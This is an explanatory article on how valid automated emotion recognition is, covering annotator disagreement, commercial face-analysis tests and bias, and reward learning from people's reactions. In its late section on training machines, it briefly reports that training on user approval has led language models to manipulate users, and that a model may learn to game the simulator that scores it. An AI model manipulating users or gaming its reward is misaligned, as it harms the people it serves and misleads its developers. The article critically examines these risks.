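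Khan and Stinson also applied two classifiers, one trained on each dataset, to FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces that annotators had labelled by apparent race. They sampled 2,650 of the results and looked at faces the software had called angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Of these faces, 23% of those labelled White were smiling, compared with 33% of those labelled Black and 38% of those labelled Southeast Asian. Another 33%, 51% and 42%, respectively, were neutral. The share of neutral faces was statistically significantly different from the White share for every other group, and the share of smiling faces was for every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people.

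These are shares of the negative answers. They don't show how often the software misreads a smile, which would require knowing how many people in each group were smiling. If Southeast Asian people smiled more often in FairFace, more smiles would appear among the wrong answers even if the software treated every smile alike. The pattern is still worrying, particularly because it also appears for neutral faces.

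Accuracy scores can hide this kind of bias. If annotators see anger more readily in Black faces, a network that learns to do the same will score higher on their labels. Khan and Stinson wanted to check the annotators for such bias, but only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to tell.

### What majority voting removes

If developers keep only the most common answer, a clip with ten votes for anger gets the same label as one with six for anger, two for sadness and two for fear. Training then doesn't reward the network for treating the second clip as ambiguous, and a prediction of "sad" for that clip counts as an error in the test.

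The majority label may depend on which annotators happened to vote. Barsoum and colleagues found that the majority among three annotators matched the majority among ten for only 46% of images. Agreement rose to about 67% with five annotators and above 80% with seven. Networks trained on the full distribution of votes also scored more than one percentage point higher than a network trained only on the majority label, even though the test counted only the majority label as correct.

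*Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested four published models on the DFEW clips. When annotators agreed, the models' confidence was close to their accuracy. The more the annotators disagreed, the more overconfident the models were.

Wang and colleagues then trained a network on the vote counts to estimate both how the votes will split and how far to trust that estimate. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.036, compared with 0.052 for an otherwise identical network trained only on the percentages, and it was no less accurate. A separate part of the network predicted how much annotators would disagree about a new clip, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the actual disagreement. A product could use these predictions to give no answer when a face is ambiguous, but the answers it did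 give would still predict annotators' votes rather than what the person feels.

### Does disagreement give the person the final say?

Inoshita uses the term "affective sovereignty" for the principle that people have the final say about their own emotions. The term comes from an earlier proposal that defended the principle on ethical grounds, whereas Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement.

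In the argument, the meaning of an emotion is the distribution of labels that annotators from some population would give under fixed instructions. A few votes give little information about that distribution. Suppose five people label a message, and two choose "confused," two "disappointed" and one "neutral." With more than twenty labels available, these votes fit many different distributions.

Small samples also make annotators look more united than they are. One measure of disagreement is the chance that two random annotators choose different labels. If $D$ is its true value and $\hat{D}_n$ the value calculated from the shares of *n* votes, then on average

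$$E[\hat{D}_n] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) D$$

For a 60–40 split, *D* is 0.48, but the average estimate from five votes is 0.38. Inoshita concludes that a system's high confidence is not evidence that it has recovered the meaning.

The moral premise is that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover. Inoshita defends it by comparing the system to a scale marked in grams, which can't settle a difference of half a gram. Inoshita gives the authority instead to the person concerned, because they have better access to the context and because a wrong label from outside could distort how they understand themselves.

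The claim about confidence is right, and the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues measured supports it. The next step is weaker because a system could learn the distribution of labels reasonably well, so the premise about quantities that no system can recover wouldn't apply. Although more annotators can't remove a 60–40 split, they can measure it. Forty of them would typically estimate it to within about eight percentage points, and multiplying $\hat{D}_n$ by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects the average error in the formula.

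The argument also shifts from how observers would label an emotion to what the emotion means to the person who has it. The job applicant may know that she was concentrating, but she has no special knowledge of how many strangers would call her angry. A good survey is a better authority than she is if "meaning" refers to the strangers' votes, but those votes don't measure what she felt or how she understands it. The limited precision of a measurement also doesn't make the person concerned an authority on what it measures.

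Inoshita anticipates part of this objection by describing the person's authority as procedural. On this view, people can misjudge their own emotions, but they put those emotions in context and take responsibility for the interpretation. This view is more plausible, but it rests on people's knowledge of the context and the harm of mislabelling them, and both reasons would matter just as much if every annotator agreed. They can justify a person's right to see and correct the label "angry", but they don't show that the person is always right about whether they were angry.

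## How well do commercial systems perform?

FaceReader, which the Dutch company Noldus sells to researchers and businesses, tracks the face in a video and scores it for the usual six emotions. *Overconfident, but angry at least* (2025), which used version 8.1, reports the developer's claim that the program recognises emotions with 96% accuracy. Independent researchers have obtained figures from 36% to 100%, and the range is wide largely because they compared the program with different things. Some checked whether it detected the right facial movements, some whether it named the emotion a person was trying to show, and a few whether its scores matched what people said they felt.

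### Detecting facial movements

Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, tested FaceReader 7 on 80 young adults who copied photographs of emotional faces. The participants practised in a mirror and repeated any expression that didn't match the photograph well enough. Certified FACS coders then recorded the facial movements at the height of each expression. FaceReader's F1 score, which falls when the software misses movements or reports false ones, was above 0.70 for 11 of the 20 action units it detects, and 0.86 for the lowered brow.

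The average of 0.63 may slightly understate the software's performance. The software reported closed eyes in 355 of the 480 clips, while the coders recorded them in only one. But the coders worked from a single still image per clip and the software analysed the whole clip, so it may have detected blinks.

The same version did much worse on people in pain. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) used 400 clips of 40 healthy adults with a painfully hot device against their legs. Averaged across the action units, FaceReader detected about 36% of the movements human coders recorded, and the coders agreed with about 43% of the movements it reported. It detected 63% of lowered brows but only 36% of tightened eyelids, the two movements the job applicant made. These faces were also fairly easy to analyse, because the researchers had left out people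 with glasses or hair over their faces, and 44 people whose faces didn't respond consistently to the pain.

Newer versions detect more kinds of movement, but not all of them well. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) used FaceReader 9 on 3,541 short clips of Dutch volunteers describing happy, proud or otherwise pleasant events in their lives. A certified coder checked 264 of the clips by hand. Only 10 of the software's 25 action units, including the smile, reached an F1 of 0.65, so the researchers discarded the other 15, including the lowered brow. People may seldom lower their brows while telling pleasant stories, which would make it harder for the software to score well on that movement. With only one coder, some of the mistakes could also be the coder's.

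Software has to find a face before it can detect any movement in it. *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software* (Burgess, Culpin and colleagues, 2023) tested FaceReader on head-mounted camera videos of parents feeding and playing with their babies at home. FaceReader's face detection rate was only about 25% compared with human coding. Poor lighting and partly hidden faces may explain many of the failures. When the software did produce a result, it was useful for predicting which expressions human coders would call positive or surprised, but poor at predicting negative ones.

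### Naming a posed emotion

On the coached faces, FaceReader 7 identified the intended emotion 80% of the time. It correctly labelled every happy face but only about half of the fearful ones, and it labelled a third of the fearful faces as surprised. It also labelled 17.5% of the disgusted faces as happy. This is good performance, but the people making the faces were working hard to match a textbook picture.

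*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) compared eight products on the same 937 videos. About half showed people posing emotions on request, and the rest showed students reacting to scenes from films and television. Fourteen people also watched all the videos and chose a label for each.

| Product | Videos matching the assigned label |
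|---|---|
| Human observers | 72% |
| Facet (Emotient) | 62% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 57% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55% |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 53% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 49% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48% |

Each product's figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of closely ranked products means little. The ranking is also out of date. Facet was already off the market when the comparison appeared, and several of the other companies have since changed or withdrawn their products.

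The two best products came close to the human observers on posed faces, but most did worse on spontaneous ones. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who built the collection, who chose the clips and assigned the emotions themselves without asking the students what they had felt. Only three of the 470 spontaneous clips were labelled "anger," compared with 196 for happiness, so the results show almost nothing about whether the products can recognise spontaneous anger.

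Subtle expressions seem to be especially hard for software. Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier test of CERT, the forerunner of Facet, in which accuracy fell from 89% on intense, stereotypical expressions to 21% on subtle ones. Human accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%.

In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021) later compared FaceReader 8, Microsoft's Azure and the Chinese service Face++ with people on posed laboratory photographs and on stills from films such as *Harry Potter* and *The Hangover*. The systems were mostly about as good as people on the posed photographs. All three did much worse on the film stills, but people also found these harder, and Azure still performed about as well as they did.

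Those accuracy figures leave out the images for which a product gave no usable result. FaceReader gave none for 74% of the film stills after the researchers applied a quality threshold, compared with 20% for Azure and less than 1% for Face++. Giving no result is better than guessing, but a buyer who sees only the accuracy figure would not know how often this happens.

### Detecting what people feel

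According to *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023), the evidence that FaceReader can detect feelings induced in a laboratory is less consistent than the evidence from posed faces. One of the clearest failures comes from a driving simulator experiment, but that experiment used DDAMFN++, a free research model, rather than a commercial product.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced the motion of a real car. The participants turned a knob throughout the ride to show how comfortable they felt. In the most stressful version, the car took a bend briskly and braked hard for a pedestrian. Comfort fell sharply, and the researchers expected to see fear and surprise on people's faces.

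They could analyse 24 of the participants. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never anyone's dominant emotion. A product that used these results to judge passengers' comfort would have classified most of them as feeling nothing and several as happy.

The software probably failed because people who felt unsafe didn't show it, which a better network couldn't fix. When the researchers watched the recordings, they found no obvious expressions that the software had missed. Some participants may have smiled with relief, in which case the software correctly read an emotion from a different moment. The participants also knew they were in a simulator, and people in real danger might show more. But passengers in an ordinary automated car will mostly feel mild unease,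 for which the simulator is a reasonable stand-in.

Skin conductance did somewhat better, because it distinguished the calm driving style from the brisk one. Yet a model that predicted comfort from the car's movements alone had an average error of 1.3 points on the 10-point scale, compared with 1.7 for a model that used only skin conductance. That advantage is partly artificial, because every participant experienced the same few rides and the test data closely resembled the training data. The result is still a useful warning to anyone planning to put a camera in a car, because the car already records how hard it brakes, and such data may predict comfort better.

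The researchers tried a second network with excellent published scores. It labelled every frame from the simulator as neutral, and did the same when they filmed themselves making exaggerated faces.

### The case for averages

Vendors can reply that many customers don't need to know how any one person feels. An advertiser, for example, wants to know which of two commercials people prefer, and independent errors tend to cancel out when averaged across many viewers.

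Good evidence supports this defence. Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026), in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, showed 88 volunteers 32 pictures of dogs, some happy and some visibly ill, while FaceReader 8 analysed their faces. For each picture, the researchers averaged the software's estimates of valence across the viewers and compared the result with the average valence the viewers reported, finding a correlation of 0.87. FaceReader's estimates of arousal did not correlate significantly with reported arousal.

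The 0.87 comes from the 45 participants whose faces were unobstructed. The others wore small electrodes on the brow and cheek, and the correlation for them was 0.46. The 0.87 was also calculated after subtracting each person's expression in the second before the picture appeared. Without that step, the correlation fell to 0.71.

Such a high correlation between averages is compatible with very poor readings of individuals. If one viewer's score has a correlation of *r* with the typical feeling a picture evokes, and viewers' errors are independent, the average score of *n* viewers has a correlation of

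$$r_n = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r^2}}$$

If the correlation for individual viewers were only 0.25, averaging the scores of 45 viewers would be enough to raise it to 0.87. That correlation of 0.25 would leave about 94% of the variation in one viewer's scores unexplained. Shepelenko and colleagues analysed only the averages for each picture, so their results don't show how well FaceReader did for individuals. An advertiser who needs only averages could therefore be satisfied with software that an employer assessing individuals shouldn't use.

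A larger audience doesn't correct errors that viewers share, such as smiles at embarrassing commercials as well as charming ones.

In *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, Höfling and Alpers (2023) recorded 219 people as they each watched eight commercials. Facial movements predicted how viewers said they felt, how much they liked the commercial, and how their attitudes to the brand changed. They also improved predictions of liking and brand attitude change after the researchers accounted for reported emotions, so the face provided some information that the questions about emotion had missed. The researchers measured people's stated intentions to buy the product, not actual purchases, and excluded another 38 people because the software had trouble detecting their faces.

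Another defence of the software is that it can be useful for measuring facial movement even if its emotion labels are wrong. Höfling and Alpers, for example, used FaceReader's movement measurements rather than its emotion scores. Manual coding is slow, and Manokara and colleagues' coder needed about 200 hours for 264 clips. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 2,700 hours. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* (2024) found that, among 58 babies, smiles alone predicted which expressions human coders would call positive better than Baby FaceReader 9's overall valence score did (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing). The valence score was barely better than guessing at separating negative expressions from neutral ones (AUC 0.58).

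Customers who buy software that detects smiles still have to work out which emotions the smiles express. In the Dutch recordings, FaceReader detected smiles in 82% of the clips about triumph and the same share of those about schadenfreude, the pleasure people take in someone else's misfortune.

### Predicting what people do

Some customers care more about behaviour than feelings. In the experiment with the dogs, participants received money and could give some of it to a real charity after seeing each picture. Pictures that produced more negative facial expressions attracted larger donations, with a strong correlation of −0.83 among participants without electrodes. Their reported valence correlated even more strongly with donations, at −0.96. A charity choosing a campaign photograph could therefore get a better answer by asking people how it made them feel.

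An employer has more reason to want a measure that doesn't rely on asking, because applicants want the job and may not answer candidly. But the employer would need evidence that the scores predict performance at work, and none of these studies measured that. The study of Taiwanese applicants by Suen and colleagues didn't either, since its software predicted answers to a questionnaire about the interview. An employer can't rely on the donation results, because they are averages over dozens of people looking at the same picture, while an interview produces one score for one person.

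HireVue, an American company that sells video-interview software, used to include facial analysis in its assessments of job applicants. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped, saying that its language analysis had improved so much that the visual analysis no longer added significant value. This is the company's own account, given while it was under public criticism, rather than an independent test. But it would be expected if applicants' words carry more information than their faces.

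### Errors that fall unevenly

In a 2018 study, Lauren Rhue, an information systems researcher, ran official photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's face service. Both services assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when she accounted for how much the players were smiling. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened.

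The study shows that two people with similar smiles could get different scores, which is hard to defend on any theory of emotion. It can't show which scores were wrong, because nobody knows how the players felt when the pictures were taken. In Khan and Stinson's later audit, classifiers gave negative labels to smiling and neutral faces, which suggests that questionable ratings aren't limited to two old products.

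In the pain study, the movements FaceReader reported were also less often correct for participants aged 40 to 65 than for those aged 20 to 39. Burgess and colleagues found differences between mothers and fathers, but they studied only 14 mothers and 13 fathers, so a few unusually expressive people could have produced those differences.

Accuracy scores can leave out another kind of unequal error. Van Elburg and colleagues had to exclude some participants because the software couldn't read their expressions reliably, and they list skin tone, glasses and looking down among the causes. If software fails more often on darker faces and researchers calculate accuracy only from the faces it could read, the score won't include those failures.

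Psychologists call a measure invariant if people in the same state tend to get the same score whatever group they belong to. For a label of "angry," this means

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{angry}, \text{group A}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{angry}, \text{group B})$$

and the same for people who aren't angry. Equal accuracy at detecting movements doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that people in group A scowl in 40% of their angry moments and people in group B in 20%, and that software detects every scowl perfectly. It will miss 60% of the anger in group A and 80% in group B. The developer could make the software more sensitive for group B, but it would then probably label more calm people in that group angry.

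A measure can be perfectly invariant across groups and still be inaccurate. In the earlier example, about 86% of the "angry" labels were wrong. If people of every race, age and sex scowled and became angry at the rates in that example, the same share of labels would be wrong for every group. Developers can make the labels more consistent across groups by adding more varied faces to the training data, but a scowl still wouldn't be good evidence of anger.

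### What companies withdrew and what they still sell

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the emotion-inference feature of its face service. It cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and groups, and privacy. Poor test results were probably not the only reason, since Küntzler and colleagues had found a year earlier that the service labelled emotions in film stills about as well as people did.

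Other companies are still selling such tools in 2026. *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, names Affectiva, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Affectiva claims on its website that combining facial analysis with other sensors gives a "complete and nuanced understanding of human behavior, actions, and thoughts." None of the tests of facial analysis comes close to supporting that claim.

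Voice products are common in call centres. The labour unions that sponsored the bill say that MetLife and Humana have used Verint's software to check that their call-centre workers sounded happy and receptive, and that supervisors received reports on which workers the software corrected most often. The unions want to ban such uses, so their description may not be neutral. The committee calls it an open question whether the tools work as advertised.

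Business groups opposing the bill defended narrower uses, such as software that detects shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. These are easier to justify because customers can check the results, for example by listening to a recording to hear whether someone shouted. Reporting that the person is "angry", rather than that they raised their voice, adds a claim about emotion without giving customers any more evidence.

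### A test that would settle the question

Suppose a company claims that its software can tell when job applicants are angry. A fair test would use recordings of real interviews, because, as *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (2020) points out, conclusions about accuracy depend on the material researchers choose. Independent researchers would fix the software version and the threshold for "angry" in advance, then test the software on people whose faces were not used to develop it.

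Soon after the interview, the applicants would report what they had felt at randomly chosen moments during it. They would report again later, in case they were slow to recognise or admit their anger. The employer would never see the answers, and the applicants would not see the software's labels until they had given both reports. The moments would be random because choosing only dramatic ones would make anger look more common, and easier to recognise, than it is.

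Such a test has to be large. If applicants are angry 5% of the time, researchers need about 2,000 moments to observe 100 angry ones. If the software detected 30 of those 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%. Comparing four groups with the same precision would take about 8,000 moments, and more if many came from the same people.

The company should also have to define success in advance. If people are angry 5% of the time, most "angry" labels will be wrong unless the software gives that label more than 19 times as often when people are angry as when they are not. The scowl in the earlier example was three times as frequent when people were angry. The results should also include the moments for which the software gives no answer, separately for each group.

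The software would also need to beat cheaper alternatives, including a person watching the video, a language model reading the transcript and a program that always answers "not angry." The last would never detect anger but would be right 95% of the time, close to the accuracy FaceReader's developer advertises.

If the employer wants to use the label to choose staff, the researchers would then have to track how well the applicants do the job once hired. The employer would hire without seeing the scores, and a year later supervisors who also hadn't seen them would rate the new employees' work. If the employer rejected everyone the software called angry, nobody would find out how well those people would have done.

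## Training machines on people's emotional reactions

A designer who trains a machine on people's emotional reactions can, like an advertiser, tolerate more mistakes than an employer judging one applicant, because the machine may average over thousands of reactions. The machine also doesn't need to distinguish anger from anxiety, as long as it can detect whether a person liked what it just did.

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. There is no such score for a good sketch or a kind reply, so developers often train a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour by how much it thinks people want it. The usual training data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs, *A* and *B*, and picks the better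 one. Developers adjust the reward model *r* so that its scores predict these choices, commonly with the formula

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people choose *A*, and a lead of one point means 73%.

People making a comparison know that they are judging and what they are judging, but comparing takes time and attention. Users rarely give explicit feedback on chatbots' answers, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which makes good data expensive. Implicit feedback consists of reactions people give without meaning to instruct a machine, such as smiles, tone of voice or leaving a conversation. People produce these reactions all the time without extra effort.

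Implicit feedback is also harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses one difficulty as

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

where *Y*\* is what the user really thinks of an answer, *T* is 1 if she reacts and 0 if she doesn't, and *Y* is what the developer sees. If *Y* is 0, she may have disliked the answer, or she may have liked it and done nothing.

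### Early systems that learned from faces

In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a program had to choose the right grip for an object on a screen, a task inspired by prosthetic arms. The experiment had only one user, who pressed a button whenever the program chose badly. Each press cost the program 5 points and sent it back to the start. Meanwhile a webcam tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. The program learned with an algorithm called Sarsa(λ), which in its simplest form works like this:

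$$Q(f,a) \leftarrow Q(f,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + Q(f',a') - Q(f,a)\,]$$

*Q*(*f*, *a*) is the program's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action *a* while the user's face looks like *f*. After each step, the program adds the reward *r* it just received to its estimate for the next face and action, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. If button presses tend to follow a displeased face, the estimate for moving forward while the user looks displeased becomes low.

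In the hardest version, every object was new. The program that could see the user's face needed about 137 button presses over 15 rounds, compared with 624 for a program that could see only the object and the grip. The program without the face was at a disadvantage because what it learned about one object didn't apply to the next. The other program could try one grip after another until the user looked pleased. It had learned to recognise approval but not which grips the user preferred, so it would have to keep watching the user's face. The user was also well trained and had been told to make simple, repeatable expressions, which makes them more like extra buttons than implicit feedback.

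In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues tried to use more natural reactions. They showed 28 people drawings by Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other things stroke by stroke, while software scored the viewers' faces for expressions such as amusement and sadness. In a pilot with seven people, viewers had smiled more at sketches with higher ratings (correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 for two kinds of smile) and frowned less. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. A second network learned to predict facial reactions from those numbers, and a third learned to change the numbers to improve the predicted reaction.

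In a blind test, 79 people chose between sketches from the two versions, preferring the retrained version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times (62% to 38%). This is good evidence that the smiles contained information about quality, because the test measured people's choices rather than more smiles. But Jaques and colleagues noticed that people also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own faces on the webcam, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble.

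Averaging can remove such errors, but not errors that depend on the sketch itself. The retrained network drew cats with larger, smiling faces, and people may smile back at a smiling cat even if the drawing is no better. The researchers collected 4,692 explicit ratings to test the system, but trained it on reactions to only 334 sketches. Training another version on explicit choices would have shown how much information the smiles lacked.

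Jaques and colleagues suggested that a machine motivated by people's expressions of satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. That doesn't follow, because a machine can please people in ways that harm them. Training on user approval has since led language models to manipulate some users.

The largest of these early studies took place in a science museum in Amsterdam. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and kept the data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The program used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Trainers gave much more feedback early on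 than later, which is one reason to look for a signal that doesn't depend on their patience.

The researchers told some trainers that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, but it learned only from their keypresses, because analysing faces accurately in real time in a museum was too difficult. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard with the scores of the friends or relatives they had come with. Afterwards, the researchers took two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 keypresses and trained a network to predict from the trainer's face whether they had pressed the positive or the negative key. The table shows how often the network was correct for people who were not in its training data. Random guessing would be correct about half the time.

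| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers heard nothing about using their faces | 66% | 73% |
| Trainers heard that their faces would count | 70% | 78% |

This is better evidence than agreement with annotators, because the correct answer was the trainer's own judgment. But the highest figure comes from people who were competing and believed their expressions mattered. The 66% figure is probably closest to what a machine could achieve with people who aren't performing for it.

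To test whether the network's predictions were accurate enough for a program to learn from, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded training sessions with those predictions in place of the keypresses. In three of the four conditions, the program did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, where the predictions were 78% accurate, it scored around 10 points in the game, compared with around 20 when every prediction was correct. The simulation was easier than learning without keypresses, because the network only had to classify moments when a trainer had pressed a key, whereas a program without keypresses would also have to find those moments.

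### Skipping the emotion label

The sketching system depended on software that labeled facial expressions as emotions such as "amusement" and "sadness." *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't use emotion labels. It learns which facial movements accompany good and bad outcomes in a task where the outcomes are known, then uses those movements to infer whether unknown outcomes are good or bad.

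In the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, and did not ask the viewers to teach. Software extracted action units and head movements from the video of the viewers, and a neural network learned to use these to predict whether the taxi had just scored +6, −1 or −5.

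The predictions could then reveal which objects were good and which were bad. If *m* is one possible ranking of the three objects, *q* is what the taxi hit and *x* is the viewer's reaction, the system updates its beliefs by

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

The system starts by treating all six rankings as equally likely, then raises the probability of those that fit the viewer's reactions. On recordings it had not trained on, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. When six of the researchers tried to infer the rankings from the viewers' faces, only one did significantly better than chance.

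The system then learned from ten new people as they watched. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a taxi that moved at random, and in seven, the system came to favour a ranking that led to the best driving.

This design avoids part of the validity problem because the network predicts outcomes directly from people's movements, without first identifying an emotion. A smile just before a crash might show amusement, embarrassment or frustration, but if people tend to smile that way before crashes, the network learns that the smile predicts a loss. The researchers could check these predictions because they had set the rewards themselves.

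The method still depends on the connection between faces and outcomes holding for other people and other tasks. Cui and colleagues tested a second task, in which a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin, with 14 of the original viewers. When the researchers pooled the viewers' reactions, the system's ranking of eight recordings had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give). The tests with new people used only the original task, so no test combined new people with a new task, which is what a product would face in every home.

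In the laboratory, the taxi's score determined the viewers' pay, so the researchers knew which outcomes the viewers should prefer. A robot vacuum's performance doesn't affect its owner's pay, so a developer would have to make a second assumption, that faces respond to a clean floor as they did to money. The viewers also sat alone with nothing else to watch, but a person at home might scowl at an email while the vacuum is working perfectly.

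Cui and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also warn that someone could secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages and use them to make the messages more persuasive.

### When people don't show that something is wrong

All of these systems need people to react visibly, which people often don't do in ordinary conversation. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues filmed 40 people who each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that has a human-like head. The robot followed a script with deliberate mistakes, in which it interrupted, said too much, left things out or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, the participants pressed a button to indicate whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

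The recordings produced 2,600 clips, and participants had reported a mistake in 27% of them. The researchers tried several networks, but the best had an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test set probably included only about four people, so that figure is imprecise. To check that the method worked at all, the researchers also tried it on 139 short internet clips of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral, and it reached an AUC of 0.78.

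People did badly too. Seventeen raters watched 20 of the conversation clips without sound and were right 56% of the time, while always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time. They identified half of the mistakes, but also called 41% of the normal exchanges mistakes. Better software probably wouldn't solve this, since the clips seem to contain very little to detect.

In an earlier experiment that Janssens and colleagues cite, software detected a robot's failures with an AUC of up to 0.66 while people followed its instructions for building with Lego. The recipe conversations had no consequences for the participants, whereas the viewers in the taxi experiment were losing money. The recipe participants could also report mistakes with the button, and the robot never responded to their faces, so they had little reason to show displeasure. If that explains the result, people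 might be more expressive with a robot that reacted to their expressions, but those expressions would then be partly deliberate.

### Whose emotion does a simulated user have?

Developers can avoid unexpressive people by simulating expressive ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small language model to give emotional support without any human users. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, played people with problems such as academic stress or a conflict with someone close. Each simulated user had a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make this person feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the score at the end of the conversation, $e_T$, divided by 100:

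$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Training raised the small model's average score on a test of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models compared. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematical ability hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable," a term borrowed from mathematics, where a program can check an answer against the correct one. Empathetic dialogue has no correct answer to check against, which is why *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "inherently non-verifiable." The scoring procedure may be consistent, but that does not make its scores accurate.

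The score is DeepSeek-V3's estimate of how a fictional user would feel. It is closer to a measure of perceived emotion than of felt emotion, because no person felt the emotion and the observer is a language model.

The evidence that the scores are realistic comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulated users. The scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships such as counselling. But DeepSeek-V3 produced both the scores and the questionnaire ratings, and it based the ratings on the thoughts it had written for the simulated users, so the correlation shows that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

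A more informative check compared the simulator with four human annotators, who read 100 conversations and judged whether the user's emotion should go up or down. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85% of the time and with one another 79%. So the simulator is about as good as a person at guessing what other people expect someone to feel, at least when the only choice is between better and worse. Nobody in the study reported their own feelings after talking to a chatbot.

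Wang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to get high scores from DeepSeek-V3 in particular. Zhang and colleagues found that four different simulators ranked ten language models similarly. This agreement gives some confidence in comparisons between ordinary models, but less in results for a model trained on one simulator's scores.

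Two experiments with real people suggest that the difference matters, although neither involved emotional support. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulated users, used other language models to score the conversations, and then had 283 people compare the assistants. An assistant trained against a language model playing a user beat the untrained version only 51% of the time, while one trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages beat it 58% of the time.

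*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and less accusatory than the people. About 49% of messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to rate the service more favourably than people did.

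Making simulated users more difficult can make the trained model worse. Wang and colleagues' model scored 79.2 when trained on easier users, but 66.4 when trained on users who were more demanding and hid more of their feelings. Even on a test with equally reserved users, the model trained on the harder users did worse, scoring 44.7 compared with 59.6. The researchers suggest that reserved users gave the model too little feedback to learn from. The people in the recipe conversations may have been even more reserved.

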